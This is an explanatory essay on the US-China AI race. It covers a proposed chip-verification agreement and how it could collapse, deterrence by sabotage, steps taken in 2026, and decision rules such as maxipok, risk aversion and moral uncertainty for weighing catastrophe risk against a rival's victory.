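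Under the plan, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and a few factories make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and could find an estimated 98.5% of them. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect. Each country would regulate its own companies, under a common limit on capability that would rise over time. The long pause at expert-level AI, described earlier, would begin in the mid-2030s. Scott Alexander wrote this account and some of the plan's text.

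Kokotajlo says the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. Some of the technology does not exist yet, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. China might agree because it also fears losing control of AI and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

That tie is also the main political difficulty. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are those Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The break-even formula can show when a concession is worth making. In the running example, an agreement that cuts the preferred side's chance of winning from 60% to 50% is still better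 than a mutual race with a 20% catastrophe risk, as long as the agreement's own risk is below 14.7%. So an American should be willing to give up some of the lead if they think an agreement would make AI much safer, but not if they think it would make AI only slightly safer.

The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A is incomplete because it explains in detail how the two governments would see all the computing power but gives no procedures for deciding what to do with that knowledge. The governments would still have to agree on when to raise the limit, probably while disagreeing about how safe the systems were.

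### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Arms control treaties often end early. Alexander's examples include the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. He also expects a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips to become dangerous after a decade or more, so he thinks the two countries in the AI race should finish the safety work within a decade or two.

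If the deal collapsed, the world could be worse off than if there had been no deal. Under Plan A, the stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to piling up dry wood near a fire. By the plan's own estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without this growth could take two weeks in 2033, or less than a day in 2040. China would also have caught up, so the United States would be less likely to win.

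Suppose the agreement in the table at the start of this section might collapse, and that a collapse would lead to an even race with a 50% risk of catastrophe. The agreement is then better than an immediate mutual race with a 20% risk only if the chance of collapse is below about 21%. Someone who thought an immediate race would almost certainly end in disaster would accept a much higher chance of collapse, since a faster race could hardly be worse. Forethought makes the same point but remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

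Forethought's suggested remedy is to stop adding chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. There would be less computing power to misuse if the deal failed, and the two countries could add chips later if needed. But software secrets leak more easily to hidden projects, and large systems with readable reasoning may be safer than smaller ones without it. Forethought is unsure which course is safer.

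Another option, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S, is a longer and more complete halt. Kokotajlo says in the comments on AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S might be better than Plan A. According to a passage hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, the choice depends partly on how stable a deal would be. If the deal would last, there is less reason to build more capable AI before it ends.

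### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other by threatening sabotage, with or without a treaty. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. Racing would then add less to a state's chance of winning, which weakens the case for it. But sabotage could start a war, and a state might strike after mistaking an ordinary project for a bid for dominance.

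Plan A builds into the agreement a threat that if either country cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within reach of the other country's forces. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival.

Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first. Here the same fear might stop a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy that country's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and much of their robotic industry, which by then might be most of the economy. The cheat could have superintelligence within a week, so even a few days of hesitation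 might be too long.

The threat in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more modest and easier to believe. If one firm cheats, the other races too, which is its best response anyway when hazards are moderate. That may deter cheating as long as the cheat can gain only a small lead before anyone notices. It would not be enough in a very fast intelligence explosion, where even a small lead could decide the outcome. A threat to race is therefore most useful early, before AI can greatly speed up its own development.

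### Steps taken in 2026

Amodei's call in September to "pace the frontier" combined several of these alternatives: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

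*Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions embedded evaluators because they could shorten the time before rivals learn of secret progress, though they do not slow anyone down themselves. They do this only if their findings reach the other companies, or a body that can act on those companies' behalf. An evaluator who reports only to the company being evaluated may improve its safety work without making a competitor more willing to slow down.

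The White House accord of 29 September does not slow anyone down either, because it covers safety controls but not speed. Later rules could still build on it, since the companies would already be used to inspection.

Progress between the two governments has been slower. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement the next day used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. Discussing incidents could help each side learn how dangerous the other thinks AI is, which matters a great deal in a trust dilemma, but it does not let either side check the other's data centres. Trump still opposed controls on AI when he spoke in Shenzhen on 19 November.

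So neither government can yet choose a verified agreement over racing. But Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Whistleblower protections, better tracking of chips and limits on the share of computing power that companies use for research would be useful even if China refused, and would give it something specific to match. The United States would lose some of its lead while it waited for an answer, but it could limit the loss by having the stricter rules lapse on a set date unless China had adopted similar ones.

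## Risk aversion, maxipok and moral uncertainty

All the comparisons so far assume that the best policy is the one with the highest expected value. Arthur Compton, a physicist who ran part of the American atomic bomb project, seems to have used a much stricter rule. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer told him that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to ignite the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton as later saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

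The passage comes from an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. His memoir, published three years earlier, tells the story in much the same words, so he probably did think this. The number is less certain. According to Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. Other accounts of the same interview put the limit at three in a million, which is nine times as high. Perhaps nobody calculated a probability. In the memoir, Compton asks for a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or sea, rather than a low enough probability, and Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, told Horgan that at the first test he worried only that the bomb's initiator might fail.

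Even three in a million is a very strict limit. With about 2.3 billion people alive, it amounts to 7,000 expected deaths, and the war was killing more than 30,000 people a day. Someone who counted only the living should have accepted a higher risk to end the war one day sooner. Compton's limit makes sense if he was also counting all later generations, or if he believed that nobody may risk human extinction, whatever the odds. It was also easier to prefer Nazi rule in 1959, when it was no longer a threat.

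### Red or dead

During the Cold War, people argued over whether it was "better red than dead". Bertrand Russell wrote in 1958 that communist rule would be better than extinction if those were the only choices, because tyrannies eventually end but extinction is permanent. The philosopher Sidney Hook replied that a country which announced this preference would invite demands to surrender, and that being ready to fight made both communist rule and extinction less likely. Russell's argument would be weaker against a regime that AI had made permanent. Hook assumed that the danger came from the enemy, but a country's readiness to fight would not deter a misaligned AI.

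The slogan compares two certain outcomes, but governments had to choose between risks. In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described nuclear deterrence as a choice between a smaller risk of a graver disaster, nuclear war, and a larger risk of a lesser one, domination by the rival superpower. He thought nobody had the numbers needed to calculate expected value, so he proposed a disaster avoidance principle, which favors the option with the lowest total probability of disaster. He meant it for cases where people can rank the outcomes and their probabilities but can't measure them, and where the disasters are of roughly the same order of magnitude. He concluded that deterrence was permissible.

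In the running example, the preferred side has a 54% chance of a safe win under restraint, so the total probability of disaster, meaning either a catastrophe or the rival's rule, is 46%. Racing lowers that probability as long as the catastrophe risk is below 28%. This is also the break-even risk at a premium of 1, because maxipok treats both disasters alike. Maxipok suits someone who can't say which disaster would be much worse, but not someone who expects the rival's rule to last 50 years and a catastrophe to last forever.

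### What counts as an acceptable outcome

Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, introduced in 2002 and restated in 2013, also replaces average values with the probability of avoiding disaster. Under this rule, someone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe either wipes out humanity and any intelligent successors early on, or permanently destroys most of the good that they could have achieved.

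Under maxipok, how much risk racing may add depends on how we classify a safe win by the rival. If that win counts as an OK outcome, it doesn't matter who wins, so no added risk is acceptable. If it counts as an existential catastrophe, the break-even risk is 28%, the same as under Kavka's principle.

Most judges would count some rival victories as existential catastrophes and others as lesser losses. In the earlier example, the rival had a 20% chance of locking in its rule, and lock-in would destroy half the value of the future. If the judge counts every lock-in as an existential catastrophe, the most risk that racing can acceptably add under maxipok is 2.8 percentage points. If the judge decides that losing half the future's value falls just short of an existential catastrophe, the limit is zero. Under expected value, the limit is 1.4 points, and a small change in the estimated loss changes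 it only slightly.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that maxipok can lead to harmful choices. In their example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the whole future 5% less valuable. Maxipok implies that people should accept that government, even though it would reduce the expected value of the future from 99% of its potential to 95%.

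They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it, with 0 marking the values without the action and 1 the values with it. Then:

change in value = (P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀)

Suppose racing carries a 15% risk in the running example and a safe win by the rival is not an existential catastrophe. The first part is (0.85 − 0.9) × 0.8, a loss of 0.04. The second is 0.85 × (0.875 − 0.8), a gain of about 0.064. Racing is therefore slightly better overall, but someone who follows maxipok counts only the loss.

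Ignoring the second part would be reasonable if nearly all possible futures were either extremely good or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to believe this, and each has a different implication for the premium:

- Any decent civilisation might eventually discover the best way to live. The rival's victory would then matter little unless it prevented that discovery. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing the arguments.
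- There might be a fairly low limit to how good a future can be, so that a happy and free society of a hundred billion people would already be close to it. A rival that ruled tolerably well might get close too, which would make the premium small. But there is no obvious limit to how bad a future can be, so futures could still differ greatly in how bad they are.
- The best use of resources might be a thousand times better than almost any other. The premium would then depend on which winner was more likely to find that use and choose it. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this one.

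They also point out that different groups might divide up space and use their shares well or badly, which would produce futures of every value in between. They think a lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and that counterexamples don't refute a rule of thumb. The commenter also suggests that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would usually give the right answer.

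Another commenter says that maxipok is easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should last. This is a real advantage, but only if each government counts a rival's victory as an OK outcome. If each sees a rival's victory as an existential catastrophe, enmity is as high as the basic race model allows, and following maxipok gives them a reason to race.

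### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility can be used to check whether a cautious judge would refuse to race at a risk well below the break-even level. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well. If the weight equals the probability, the result is the ordinary expected value. A cautious judge might square the probability, so that a 90% chance counts as 81% and a 50% chance as 25%.

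In the running example, a safe win by the rival is 0.5 better than a catastrophe, and a safe win by the preferred side is another 0.5 better. With squared probabilities:

value = 0.5(1 − r)² + 0.5((1 − r)p)²

For a cautious judge, restraint is worth 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.2916, or about 0.551. Racing is worth the same to this judge when the catastrophe risk is 16.0%, compared with 17.7% for a judge who maximises expected value. The difference is small because a cautious judge also dislikes the mediocre outcome, a safe win by the rival, and racing makes that outcome less likely.

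The table shows how extreme the caution has to be before it rules out nearly all added risk. The second column gives the value of a gamble with a 50% chance of catastrophe and a 50% chance of a safe win by the preferred side.

| Weight given to probability p | Value of an even chance | Break-even risk | Risk that racing may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 17.7% | 7.7 points |
| p² | 0.25 | 16.0% | 6.0 points |
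| p⁵ | 0.03 | 12.5% | 2.5 points |
| p¹⁰ | 0.001 | 10.4% | 0.4 points |

These figures hold only if the rival's win is worth 0.5 regardless of how the judge feels about gambling. But the judge found the premium earlier by imagining a bet, and a dislike of bets would affect the answer. If a judge who squares probabilities is indifferent between a safe win by the rival and a coin toss between catastrophe and victory, the rival's win must be worth only 0.25 to them. Their break-even risk is then 20.8%, higher than the ordinary one. Squaring the probabilities while keeping the rival's win at 0.5 would count this judge's caution twice.

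Critics of Buchak's theory object that it lets the choice between two gambles depend on outcomes the gambles share, even though those outcomes seem irrelevant.

Maximin, the most cautious rule, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If catastrophe is the worst outcome, racing and restraint tie, because catastrophe is possible under both. The natural way to break the tie is to make the worst outcome as unlikely as possible, which rules out any added risk of catastrophe. The judge would then refuse to race even if racing guaranteed victory and added a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. If the judge's premium were slightly above 1, a safe win by the rival would be the worst outcome, and the same rule would favour racing whatever the added risk of catastrophe. Few people are sure enough about which outcome is worse to let the whole decision depend on it.

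### When the judge is unsure what matters

Suppose the judge thinks two moral views are equally plausible. On the first, the premium is 0.1 because a catastrophe would prevent countless good future lives, and the break-even risk is 11.4%. On the second, the premium is 1 because life without political freedom is no better than extinction, and the break-even risk is 28%. The average premium is 0.55, which gives a break-even risk of 18.6%.

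However, the average assumes that the gap between catastrophe and a safe win by the preferred side is equally large on both views. A believer in the first view could object that catastrophe is far worse on that view than on the other. Suppose instead that the gap between a safe win by the preferred side and a win by the rival is equally large on both views. Catastrophe is then ten times as bad as the rival's victory on the first view and equally bad on the second, so on average it is 5.5 times as bad. The premium is 1/5.5, or 0.18, and the break-even risk is 12.6%. With the judge's confidence in each view unchanged, racing may now add only 2.6 points of risk instead of 8.6.

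MacAskill and Assadi describe several ways to put moral theories on one scale. One is to treat the difference in value between the best possible outcome and an outcome with no value as equal in every theory. Another is to do the same with the badness of a small harm, such as a stubbed toe. Philosophers have not settled which method is right, or whether such comparisons are meaningful.

Some methods also give extreme views too much power. If the judge gives a 1% chance to a view on which catastrophe is a million times as bad as the rival's victory, and treats the rival's victory as equally bad on every view, that view outweighs the other 99% and the premium falls to about 0.0001. An even more extreme view would outweigh that one, unless the judge thought it correspondingly less likely.

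A judge could avoid putting moral views on a common scale by imagining a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its plausibility and the delegates bargain. In the running example, one delegation wants a limit of 11.4% and the other wants 28%, but they might agree on a policy that both prefer to a limit in between, such as racing only if a law requires a pause before the most dangerous stage. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses this idea to defend studying existing people's interests separately, as one "caucus" among several.

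### Counting only people alive now

That study is a working paper by Bostrom, who now looks at the question from a very different angle. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they count only their own lives. He compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now living will die without medical progress. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep their risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. Building it now is then better than never building it if:

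(1 − risk of death for everyone) × 1,400 > 40

So any risk below about 97% would be worth taking.

The 97% figure compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. The choice in a race is usually between building it somewhat sooner or somewhat later, so the figure doesn't support racing. In the running example, racing saves 4.2 months. If the risk after waiting is 10% and it makes no difference who wins, Bostrom's assumptions justify only about 0.8 percentage points of added risk to save that time, which is roughly the chance that a person would die while waiting.

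Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would double their remaining years or kill them, because extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. If we apply his risk-aversion curve to the simple choice between now and never, the limit on acceptable risk falls only from 97% to about 93%. In his timing models, risk aversion favors waiting somewhat longer but does not change the overall picture. He concludes that developers should generally move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before using it fully, though he says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

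In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Another objection starts from Bostrom's footnote saying that the 97% can stand for the expected share of people who die. The same calculation would then approve of killing 97% of humanity to give the remaining 3% very long lives, which most people would find monstrous even if a lottery chose the survivors. How a policy distributes harm seems to matter as well as the average harm.

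An impartial view gives more weight to future generations, which justifies a longer wait before deploying AI. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the danger of deployment against other threats to humanity. He finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. In his model, the best time to deploy is when the yearly gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk of catastrophe from those other threats. If that risk is 0.1%, as in an earlier invented example, humanity should wait until another year would raise its chance of a safe outcome by only 0.1%. Someone who counts only existing people, and faces a 2.5% risk of dying each year, would stop waiting when the gain fell to about 2.4%.

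The premium also changes if only existing people count. If either winner would share the new medicine with everyone, people would get most of the benefit whoever won, and the premium could be small. If the rival would withhold it from people on the losing side, those people would live 40 more years instead of 1,400, and their premium would be about 0.97. So on this view the case for racing depends heavily on whether the rival would share, and neither government has much reason to promise that convincingly in advance.

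### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures might be far worse than extinction. MacAskill and Assadi imagine one in which vast numbers of beings live very long lives of extreme suffering, and they point out that adding more such beings would always make it worse.

Even a small chance that the rival's win leads to mass suffering could dominate the comparison. Suppose a safe win by the rival is usually worth 0.5, but leads to mass suffering one time in 20. If that future is more than 9.5 times as bad as the preferred side's victory is good, a safe win by the rival is on average worse than catastrophe, and the premium exceeds 1.

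This supports racing less than it first appears to, because the preferred side could also cause such a future. So could a misaligned AI, in which case catastrophe would itself be worth less than zero. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that large numbers of people would live lives worse than death if they were free to end them, but makes an exception for suffering created deliberately to threaten people who care about it. Such threats seem more likely between hostile powers with advanced AI than between powers that have learned to cooperate, so racing might increase the danger it was meant to prevent. Someone who worries mainly about extreme suffering therefore needs to ask which policy makes it least likely, which depends only partly on the chance of winning.

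### Risks imposed on people who never agreed to them

Each of these rules is meant for a single decision-maker, but everyone bears the risk. Roughly four fifths of people live outside the United States and China and have no vote in either country. Most American voters have never been asked how much extinction risk they would accept for a better chance of beating China, and Chinese citizens can't vote their government out. Compton and his colleagues secretly set their limit for all of humanity.

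A rule that required everyone's consent to a risk would forbid nearly everything, including driving, which endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. But pedestrians benefit from roads, many of them also drive, and an injured one can sue. Nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that killed everyone. A person in Indonesia might also gain very little from an American victory in the AI race, while facing the same chance of dying as an American.

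Not everyone consents to restraint either. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, and that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain if superintelligence comes early. Some of them could die because of a slowdown. Many people think it is harder to justify creating a new danger, as a racer does, than failing to remove an old one, as someone who holds back does. Others see no moral difference if the number of deaths is the same.

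A judge could take the objection seriously, without giving everyone a veto, by averaging the premiums of all the people exposed to the danger. Suppose a fifth of them have a premium of 0.5 and the rest have a premium of 0.1. If their scales are comparable, the average is 0.18, and racing in the running example could add about 2.5 points of risk and still be worthwhile, instead of 7.7. A risk of five points would be worthwhile for the fifth who care most about who wins but too high for the rest, who could reasonably complain that they were being made to risk their lives over a contest they cared much less about.
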